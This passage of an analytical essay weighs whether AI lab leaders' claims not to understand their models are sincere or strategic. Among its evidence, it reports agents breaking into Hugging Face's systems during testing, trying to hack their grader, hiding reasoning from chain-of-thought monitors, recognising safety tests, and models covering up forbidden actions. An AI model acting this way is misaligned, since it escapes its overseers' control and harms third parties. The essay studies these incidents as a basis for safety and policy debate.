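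The disagreement matters because a company can use iterative deployment to argue either for small steps with long pauses or for releasing a model now, on the grounds that only its users will reveal its faults. In the second case, the public takes on some of the risk of finding out whether the model is safe. That may be fair when the faults are embarrassing or easily reversed, like Bard's invented books, but it is much harder to defend when a single failure could do great damage.

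OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) contains evidence for and against the view that testing makes up for missing understanding. It describes giving staff limited access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

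That is a reasonable conclusion, since a small group of users found the faults before the public could. But the same episode weakens the claim that OpenAI had characterised its models' behaviour well, because a company that needs real use to find new kinds of failure doesn't fully know what it is releasing at each step.

### Altman in September 2026

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing itself caused harm before any release. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

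On 1 September, Altman previewed GPT-6 Astra in a post on X, writing that no one fully understands "the consequences of this". "This" refers to the first half of his sentence, "AI is getting extremely capable", and the rest of the post concerns caution, safeguards and the coming release. Sriram (2026), in *OpenAI is launching Astra AI model soon*, quotes his line that it was "more important than ever for capabilities and safeguards to advance together". Altman was writing about the effects of powerful AI, whereas his Geneva remark about interpretability concerned what happens inside a model.

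Some readers conflated the two. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) quotes the sentence, describes Astra as a model "we may never fully understand", and mentions a report that a new technique hid some of its reasoning. OpenAI disputes that report. The report may still be correct, but Altman's sentence is not evidence for it.

The next day Altman told Axios (2026) that "it has all gone quite well so far", and better than people had expected. He said the challenge was growing as models became more capable, but that OpenAI also had better tools for meeting it. This is the simplest form of the argument from the record. In the same interview, though, he said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Good results with past models are limited evidence about models with new capabilities.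 Altman seemed to accept this, because he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace of releases from then on.

He didn't say that OpenAI would wait for interpretability. That week, the company justified release mostly with tests of behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first.

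In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced one dangerous tendency. But the company designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in, when it knew what to look for, so Astra's clean result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

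Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's safeguards have included classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. Such a classifier can be useful even if no one has traced the mechanism behind that activity.

### How far the comparison with people holds

That September, Axios wrote that labs test a model much as you'd test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. But a test of a person relies on what the examiner already knows about people. A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour and then let them drive for decades, because the examiner can assume that someone who stops for one pedestrian will recognise another in a different coat. People share a body plan, senses, fears and years of childhood, so someone's success at one task is good evidence that they can do similar ones. The same inference can fail for a model. Pomerleau's steering network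 drove well until it reached a bridge, because it had been following the grass beside the road, and the bridge had none.

In response to Norvig, the statistician Roger Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, thought it reasonable to say that people can't reliably explain their own decisions, but noted that entire fields study how humans decide. Researchers can therefore know a lot about people without understanding their neurons.

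A defender can answer that testing can replace this background knowledge. A lab can come close to watching a model perform the same task ten thousand times, which nobody can do with a surgeon. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so what the lab learns from testing one copy applies to all of them.

The extra tests cannot rule out rare failures. A model that passes all of *n* independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3/*n*, because a model that failed that often would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test. A million clean tests therefore leave room for 3,000 failures in a billion requests. This also assumes that later requests resemble the tests, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that don't. Identical copies of a model also share the same blind spots, so a blind spot can endanger the users of every copy, whereas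 one surgeon's endangers only that surgeon's patients.

Long experience is harder to replace. People have had thousands of years to learn how other people fail, and they have developed audits, second opinions and rules against working while drunk. A model may be only months old when its successor is released. Defenders of this view reply that iterative deployment keeps each model similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. Sometimes they do, but the failures OpenAI found in its long-running model show that a new ability can also bring new kinds of mistakes.

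Liability also gives surgeons a reason to be careful, since a careless one can lose money or a licence. Nobody can sue or imprison a model. A defender of testing can say that the company is liable instead, as an employer is for its staff, and that it can retrain or withdraw a faulty model faster than a profession can change its habits. This is only a partial answer, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the company more careful but does not make the model's behaviour easier to predict.

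The person who acts on a model's advice may be liable as well. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's project to build the quiz-playing computer Watson, told Axios in 2017 that he wouldn't rely on a machine's decision without its reasons: "I need an explanation. I wanted to be able to critique it." The explanation might be false, as Norvig could reply, but it can still contain a factual claim that a doctor or loan officer can check, and finding an error in it may stop a bad decision.

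Drugs are in some ways a better comparison for the labs, since doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. But a drug's formula stays the same after its trials, and it is approved for a limited set of uses, while people ask a chatbot for almost anything. A regulator also decides whether a drug's trials are good enough, rather than the company that makes it. Altman supported licensing and testing requirements for powerful models in his Senate testimony of May 2023. Axios reported that American labs still faced no required oversight from any federal agency when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026.

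## The view that missing understanding is the danger

In March 2021, two years before Pichai defended Bard on *60 Minutes*, Sutskever told Kahn that neural networks' mistakes are difficult to analyse because "we don't understand how these neural networks work". He said nobody knew whether the networks were reliable or had "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing".

A test only reveals faults that show up on inputs someone thought to try. Someone who knew how a network reached its answers could work out which other inputs would fool it. In the research Kahn was reporting, for example, OpenAI's researchers had looked inside CLIP, an image classifier trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and found that it linked written words and symbols very strongly to the things they stand for. Putting a large "$$$" sign on a dog might therefore make CLIP label it a piggy bank. Testing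 CLIP on thousands of ordinary dog photographs would probably never have revealed this.

Sutskever made this modest claim while discussing errors and bias in an image classifier. He thought OpenAI could correct the biases it had found with a fairly small number of extra training examples. Kahn quotes nothing from him about AI escaping human control or about holding models back until people understood them.

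### Why Amodei calls the ignorance unprecedented

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published on his own website in April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed when they learn that AI companies don't understand their own creations. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

His reason is that developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it directly. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake despite getting most things right. He compares developers to gardeners, who choose the species, the sunlight and the trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape or fully explain it afterwards.

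People sold aspirin before anyone knew how it worked, so "unprecedented" is too strong if it means that nobody has ever sold a product without understanding it. Amodei himself lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as things people understand in principle but not in detail. The claim is easier to defend for machines. Engineers have usually known what each part of a machine is for, because they put it there.

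### The risks he traces to it

Amodei says many of the risks of AI ultimately result from the opacity of the models. The link is strongest for deception. He thinks training could give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Developers can look for such a tendency by talking to the model, as Anthropic does, but he compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. Possible deception is a serious problem for the argument that a long record of good behaviour can replace understanding, because a deceptive model might build such a record too.

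The same problem makes the danger hard to prove. When Amodei wrote the essay, experimenters had got models to lie by training them in somewhat artificial ways, but he knew of no evidence that a model had developed a general intention to deceive people to gain power. He said he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments for the danger compelling and with people who found them laughable. He expected that if anyone found a "smoking gun", it would most likely be by looking inside a model.

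Misuse depends less on opacity. Amodei worries that people will use models to make biological or cyber weapons. He also worries that developers can find a "jailbreak", a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, only by trying it. If they could see inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. That would help a company that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it would not stop a government or criminal group that controlled a model and wanted it to comply.

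He lists missed benefits among the other consequences. Banks can't use a model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation, and biologists can get accurate predictions about DNA and proteins that teach them little biology. He also asks whether AI systems might be sentient. He says a model's own reports would be poor evidence, because its makers might have accidentally trained it to pretend to be fine.

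### The race and the goal for 2027

Amodei wants interpretability to become something like a medical scan. A developer would scan a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks and other faults, try to fix them through further training, and then scan again. He warns developers not to train a model directly on the scan results, because the model could learn to pass the scan while keeping its faults. Even using the results repeatedly to adjust training would gradually make the scan less trustworthy.

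Anthropic was far from this in April 2025. It had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's features.

He described the situation as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Because such systems would have so much autonomy, he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. On his estimates, then, such systems might well arrive several years before interpretability could reliably diagnose their problems.

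Anthropic's official goal had an earlier deadline. The company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The deadline may be earlier because this is a lower standard than the full scan, or because Amodei wanted an ambitious target to push his researchers. Either way, it would be wrong to quote the goal as his prediction. He didn't say what would count as "reliably" or "most", so it will be hard to judge whether Anthropic has met it.

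To improve the odds, Amodei asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He added that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked this should invest in it too. He also invited academics, especially neuroscientists, to join the field.

His requests to governments were mild. He opposed a law requiring companies to scan their models, because the method was too immature for anyone to know what such a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. He also supported controls on exporting chips to China. If these gave democracies a lead of one or two years, he argued, they could use part of it to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems.

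But in a footnote, he doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down to address risk, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. So in 2025 he thought that not understanding powerful AI was close to unacceptable, but his main remedy was to speed up the research.

### Whether interpretability could certify a model as safe

That remedy depends on interpretability eventually being good enough. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, argued in 2025 that it may never be for superintelligent systems. Writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he said he did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking such systems' safety, "with interpretability or otherwise".

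Nanda also argued that it is hard to prove a model has no mechanism for deception. Researchers who find such a mechanism have learned something important, but if they find none, they may have missed one. He asked how much of a model they would need to understand before they could rule deception out, and whether 90%, 99% or even 99.99% would be enough.

In the comments on the post, one reader replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another agreed in principle but said that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. A reader with experience in neuroscience questioned one of the best reasons for optimism, that researchers can record and change everything inside a network. This reader thought neuroscientists would welcome such access to a brain,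 but that it wouldn't solve the basic problems holding their field back.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous fault, and that a scan catches half of them with no false alarms. Five of the 95 models it clears would still be dangerous, so the risk for a model that passes would fall from 10% to about 5%. If the scan caught nine of the ten, the risk would fall to about 1%. Either improvement is worth having, but neither would justify certifying a system that could do enormous damage. In practice, nobody knows the detection rate. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many they find, but they can't count the natural faults that every scan has missed.

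Nanda still thinks the research is worthwhile. In a passage quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), he said he was optimistic that interpretability could "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". He also thought its value for systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify the investment. In the post he objected to treating interpretability as the only real way to detect deception, because neither it nor testing is highly reliable and the two together should do better than either alone. Developers could also create situations in which a model that was hiding its intentions might reveal them.

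He said much the same in his 80,000 Hours interview. He no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model wasn't deceiving anyone, but he didn't think anything else could either. He had become enthusiastic about probes, simple classifiers that test for a particular kind of activity inside a model, which he called boring but said worked.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to give up on interpretability, but it also raises a problem for Amodei. A company could meet the 2027 goal of detecting most problems and still be unable to conclude that a model with a clean scan was safe. If ignorance is the danger, an imperfect scan only reduces the danger, and the company still has to decide how much is acceptable.

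### Where the 2027 goal stands

Both leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to understand models completely. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems where they could measure success. In a talk explaining the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

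Anthropic's team reported a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully, but over the previous year had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring models for bad intentions they don't state, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour that has already happened.

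Anthropic hasn't necessarily dropped its goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Detection doesn't require a complete account of a model, and the new priorities are arguably closer to it than the old ones were. But the company doesn't seem to have met the goal. Lindsey describes a growing need to catch misaligned behaviour during training and in use, and Claude models have carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When the update appeared, Anthropic had less than a month left if "by 2027" meant the start of the year, or about thirteen months if it meant the end.

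Interpretability has also become more urgent, because it may have to detect problems that developers could previously have caught by reading a model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read its chain of thought may miss more of what it is doing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

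### From faster research to slower AI

By 2026, missing understanding was a smaller part of Amodei's account of the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, he divided the risks of powerful AI into five groups: AI systems might act against people on their own initiative; terrorists or other individuals might use them for destruction; dictators or companies might use them to seize power; they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth; and the speed of change might destabilise society in other ways.

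He presents interpretability mainly as a defence against AI acting on its own, alongside better training, monitoring with public disclosure, and legislation. To explain what it adds, he describes a clockwork watch that keeps good time but will break down next month. Opening the case may reveal the worn part, which can't be detected by looking at the hands. In the same way, a developer who could see how a model works might be able to predict what it would do in a situation too dangerous or unusual to test.

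He also had a new reason to distrust tests, because a model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise a safety test, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe it was not being evaluated.

In discussing terrorism, Amodei assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems already do what people want. He is still very worried, above all about biological weapons, because a model that follows instructions could give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. The danger here comes from the person making the request, though understanding the model perfectly might help its makers block it.

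In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. He said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had convinced him. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

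The first reason still involves missing understanding, but the new element is speed. If AI systems design their successors, researchers will have less time to study each one. The Hugging Face attack worried him because of what the agents did, which people could see without looking inside them. In 2025 he had expected interpretability to provide the most convincing evidence of danger, but the attack did more to change his mind.

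Understanding matters more in Amodei's plans for the extra time. He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Ball (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that he would spend the time on interpretability, training models to behave well, better testing, and "operational excellence", which includes monitoring models and isolating them securely. Ball objects that all four produce knowledge that stays inside the companies, so the people who have to decide whether to trust a model's answer may be no better informed.

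Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, "how well we can look inside it", and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. None of the five principles he proposes for legislation is named after interpretability, though testing and auditing could include it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this outlook the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

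Most of Amodei's case for slowing down would still hold even if interpretability were progressing well. Automated research would still shorten the time available for testing and security, and agents that attack other companies would still be dangerous. But his case also assumes that nobody yet understands models well enough to rule out worse behaviour. If someone could rule it out, the Hugging Face attack would look more like an ordinary security failure that OpenAI could fix.

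### The objection that they keep building

Amodei's stated view appears to conflict with his company's continued work on more powerful models. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

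Amodei replies that a careful company at the front of the field can make the whole industry safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its safety methods, and they have to compete with it for staff. When someone turns down a job at a rival because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the rival why. He says once a few people have done this, the rival almost always becomes much more interested in the practice. If Anthropic stopped, other developers would continue, and he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

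He admits that although a leading company has the most influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check some of those sacrifices, but nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic, so nobody can tell from the record whether the company has reduced the risk overall.

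The strategy also suits some safety practices better than others. A rival can publish a risk report or hire more interpretability researchers without falling far behind. A company that waits until people understand a model before building a stronger one could lose the lead that gives it influence, and its rivals would have little reason to wait too. But if missing understanding is the main danger, waiting is the most obvious response.

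Anthropic has taken what Amodei describes as an experiment and a first small step in this direction. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this step is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. He had previously likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the details.

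The comparison assumes there is a precipice nearby, which Amodei would dispute. He says he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a serious commitment, but he has not said what evidence would change his mind. In 2025 he argued that opacity makes it hard to know how dangerous AI systems are. If that is still true, Anthropic could pass the point where it should stop and not realise it.

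## The view that professed ignorance serves the companies

Most of Amodei's critics accept that he means what he says about how little anyone understands AI models. Other critics, many of them social scientists and linguists, think a statement like "nobody understands it" can benefit a company even if it is true, because it can excuse harm, distract from what the company keeps secret or make a product sound miraculous.

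### Secrecy, training and complexity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, gave three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reached a decision about them. The company or government that runs the algorithm may keep it secret. People may lack the technical training to read it. Or it may be so large, and so much a product of mathematical optimisation, that even an expert learns little from reading it.

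Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a job applicant was once convicted of fraud, and she demands to know why. The company may refuse to say whether its training data included articles about someone with the same name. She probably couldn't do anything with the model's weights if the company gave them to her. Even an expert who had both the weights and the data might be unable to trace how the model produced the sentence. If a spokesman tells her that nobody knows why the model said it, he is right that an expert might not be able to explain it, but the company could still search its training data for her name.

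Something similar may have happened on *60 Minutes* in 2023, when Pelley said a Google program had picked up Bengali without being trained on it and Pichai talked about black boxes. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, pointed out that Google's own paper on its PaLM model listed Bengali as about 0.026% of the training data. If the program was PaLM, its training data partly explained the ability. How it learned so much from so little text was still a real question, but a narrower one than the broadcast presented.

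In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. A year later, the Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company had trained its video model, Sora, on YouTube videos. She said she wasn't sure. She may not have known, but someone at OpenAI could have found out, whereas nobody can yet work out most of what happens inside a model.

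Elon Musk claimed in a lawsuit that OpenAI stopped describing its models' training and internal details in order to profit. Public Citizen, a consumer group that has pressed regulators to examine OpenAI, has highlighted this claim. Musk cofounded OpenAI but owned a competitor by the time he sued, and he dropped the suit in June 2024, four months after filing it, according to Contrary Research.

Researchers would not fully understand the models even if companies disclosed more about them. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo, a language model whose weights, code and training data anyone can download, and researchers still can't explain step by step why it produces one word rather than another. Companies therefore aren't inventing the complexity to protect their secrets. A fairer criticism is that they sometimes talk about complexity when asked about something they could disclose.

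### Enchanted determinism and advertising

In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, who study the social effects of technology, describe a way of talking about AI that combines claims of superhuman accuracy with an inability to explain that accuracy. The sociologist Max Weber had called modern life disenchanted because people believed they could in principle master anything by calculation. Campolo and Crawford note that experts and journalists often describe neural networks as magic, even though the networks only calculate.

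Campolo and Crawford cite a study that claimed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Such a claim is hard to dispute, because if the network can detect more than people can, anyone who disagrees with its label must be wrong. Nobody has to defend the label either, if nobody can explain how the network produced it. Campolo and Crawford conclude that describing systems this way protects their makers from accountability while the systems continue to sort people.

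Altman's Geneva interview fits this view closely, because he vouched for the behaviour of systems whose inner workings he couldn't explain. Amodei instead treats the lack of understanding as a reason to distrust the models, including his own company's, so the view fits him poorly.

Emily Bender, the linguist who criticised Pichai's comparison with the human mind, thinks talk of mysterious machines is advertising. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They wrote that labs were racing to build "digital minds" that "not even their creators" could understand, as quoted by Contrary Research. Bender replied in a blog post that nobody was building digital minds. She agreed that there were open questions about how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, but said researchers could answer them more easily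 if the labs disclosed their data and methods. In a joint statement, she and three researchers who had written an earlier paper with her on the risks of language models called the letter hype that drew attention away from present harms, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

The complaint about disclosure has held up better than the complaint about hype. Warnings about powerful machines are harder to dismiss as salesmanship now that agents have broken into another company's systems without being told to. The people who profit most from AI also don't always present it as mysterious. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most labs use, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he knew how AI worked and that it was no different from a microwave.

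### Rudin's argument that opacity is a choice

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds rule-based systems, made a narrower objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that people often use black boxes where a readable model would do just as well. Her main example was COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Its formula is a trade secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues had found a few lines of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately.

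She also argued that an after-the-fact explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. She thought nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. But a company that can charge for a secret formula would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

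Rudin's evidence came mostly from problems where the data already consists of meaningful facts, such as someone's age or number of convictions. No interpretable model comes close to large language models at general tasks like conversation, translation or programming, so a lab leader who admits to not understanding a chatbot isn't rejecting an interpretable one that works as well. Her argument applies more directly to a bank that uses the chatbot to judge loan applications. The bank can choose a simpler model, and it can't excuse an unexplained refusal by saying that nobody understands neural networks.

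### Which way the incentives push

If lab leaders profess ignorance because they benefit from it, the benefit should come from people whose opinions matter to them, but those people want different things.

Investors like signs of power, and a leader who says a product is too powerful to understand is also telling them that it is powerful. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. But a company selling shares to the public must also disclose what could go wrong. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

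The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length is weak evidence of a confession or a boast, since the same section in the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, Anthropic made itself sound calmer than it is because it needed to sell shares, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

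Recruits probably push leaders towards candour. Unsolved problems attract many researchers, and people who worry about AI would rather work for someone who shares the worry. Recruits are also hard to fool for long, because they can see how much the company knows once they join.

Professing ignorance can also put off cautious customers, such as the mortgage lenders Amodei mentions, because a bank is unlikely to want a product whose mistakes nobody can explain. Anthropic gets around this partly by using its caution as a selling point. Ortutay reports that it courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. This approach works only if those customers believe Anthropic has the problem under control.

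Competition gives every lab a reason to keep its data and methods secret. It also makes "nobody understands these models" more comfortable to say than "we don't understand ours", since a lab is unlikely to lose sales over a weakness that every rival shares. Anthropic, which hopes to profit from interpretability, also gains if buyers come to see opaque models as dangerous.

A company's incentive to profess ignorance to regulators depends on what it wants from them. Andreessen Horowitz told governments in 2023 that the black-box problem was solved, presumably because it expected an admission of ignorance to invite regulation. A large lab might welcome some rules if smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Ignorance can also be a reason to delay a rule, as when Amodei argued that scanning methods were too immature for a law to require them.

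### Courts and the California suit

Critics who think professed ignorance excuses the companies would expect it to help them most in court. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In the next paragraph, Bonta writes that OpenAI is "well aware" that its models "do not behave predictably".

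On this argument, a company can foresee harm from its model without being able to predict what form it will take, just as someone who leaves a toddler alone with a box of matches can foresee a fire without knowing which curtain will burn. Knowing that a model is unpredictable is therefore a reason to contain it better, and a company that admits the unpredictability has less excuse for failing to do so.

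Bonta's case also doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew about the models' inner workings, since a company can secure and monitor a test environment without understanding them. He alleges that OpenAI tested the models without the safeguards it puts on public versions, in an environment with exploitable flaws. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and that by its own account it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. At a press conference, Bonta rejected the notion "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

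OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Ignorance could help a defendant under California's product liability law, which generally requires a manufacturer to warn only about dangers it knew of or that the science of the day could have revealed. A company might therefore argue that nobody could have known of the danger. But Bonta is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The argument would also be awkward for OpenAI because, as Bonta points out, it has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

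In another suit that month, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand". They argue that the companies can't protect the public from systems they don't understand. They cite warnings by Altman, Amodei and Musk as evidence of the danger, treating the kind of statements that Bender considers advertising as admissions.

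Saying nothing is risky too. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public with assurances that its experiments ran under strict control. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). He also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which gives a chief executive his own reason to be careful about what he admits to knowing.

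A public admission of ignorance makes it harder to prove that a company deceived people, but easier to prove that it knowingly took a risk. It probably raises the company's legal risk overall unless the company can also show that it took precautions to match. Company lawyers may well prefer to warn everyone in general terms, without describing any particular failure.

### Telling sincere statements from strategic ones

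A leader can sincerely believe something that is also useful to say, so showing that the company benefited proves little about motive. Internal documents would be better evidence. The critics would have a strong case if engineers had traced the cause of a failure and their chief executive then called it a mystery, or if a memo recommended "nobody understands it" as a reply to awkward questions. Their case would be weaker if staff expressed the same uncertainty in private as their leaders did in public.

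Lawsuits may bring such documents out, because each side can demand records from the other. California's suit already contains one comparison between private and public statements. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of incident, and they come from the party suing OpenAI. If the comparison is fair, OpenAI admitted to less trouble in public than in private, which supports the charge of secrecy and undermines the idea that the company was exaggerating its lack of control for effect. Florida's allegation about suppressed warnings supports the same conclusion.

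Timing is also useful evidence. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI model to advertise, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His remark concerned danger, though, not whether anyone understood neural networks. Employees who speak under their own names are another check. Before Anthropic's share filing, The State of AI noted that if the company underplayed the risk of extinction, Evan Hubinger, one of its alignment leads, would be on record contradicting it.

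People with no model to sell also say that nobody fully understands these systems. Burrell treated complexity as a real obstacle, separate from secrecy, and Bender accepts that open questions remain. Their agreement doesn't show what Altman or Pichai was thinking, but it makes a hidden motive less necessary to explain the executives' claims of ignorance, since people often say things simply because they are true.

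Ignorance doesn't explain why the companies withhold what they do know. Bonta writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to protect security details and trade secrets. But a lab that wants outsiders to help it understand its models could start by telling them what went wrong in each of the 80 incidents.

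## Whether the claims changed or only the speakers and occasions

In 2019 Brockman called the black box a "myth" on a conference stage, and in 2025 Amodei wrote in a long essay on his own website that developers' ignorance of their own creations was "essentially unprecedented". These two remarks alone don't show that the industry lost confidence, because different people made them on different kinds of occasions, and neither man need have changed his mind. It helps to compare statements made on the same kind of occasion, and then statements made by the same person.

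### Prepared statements to Congress

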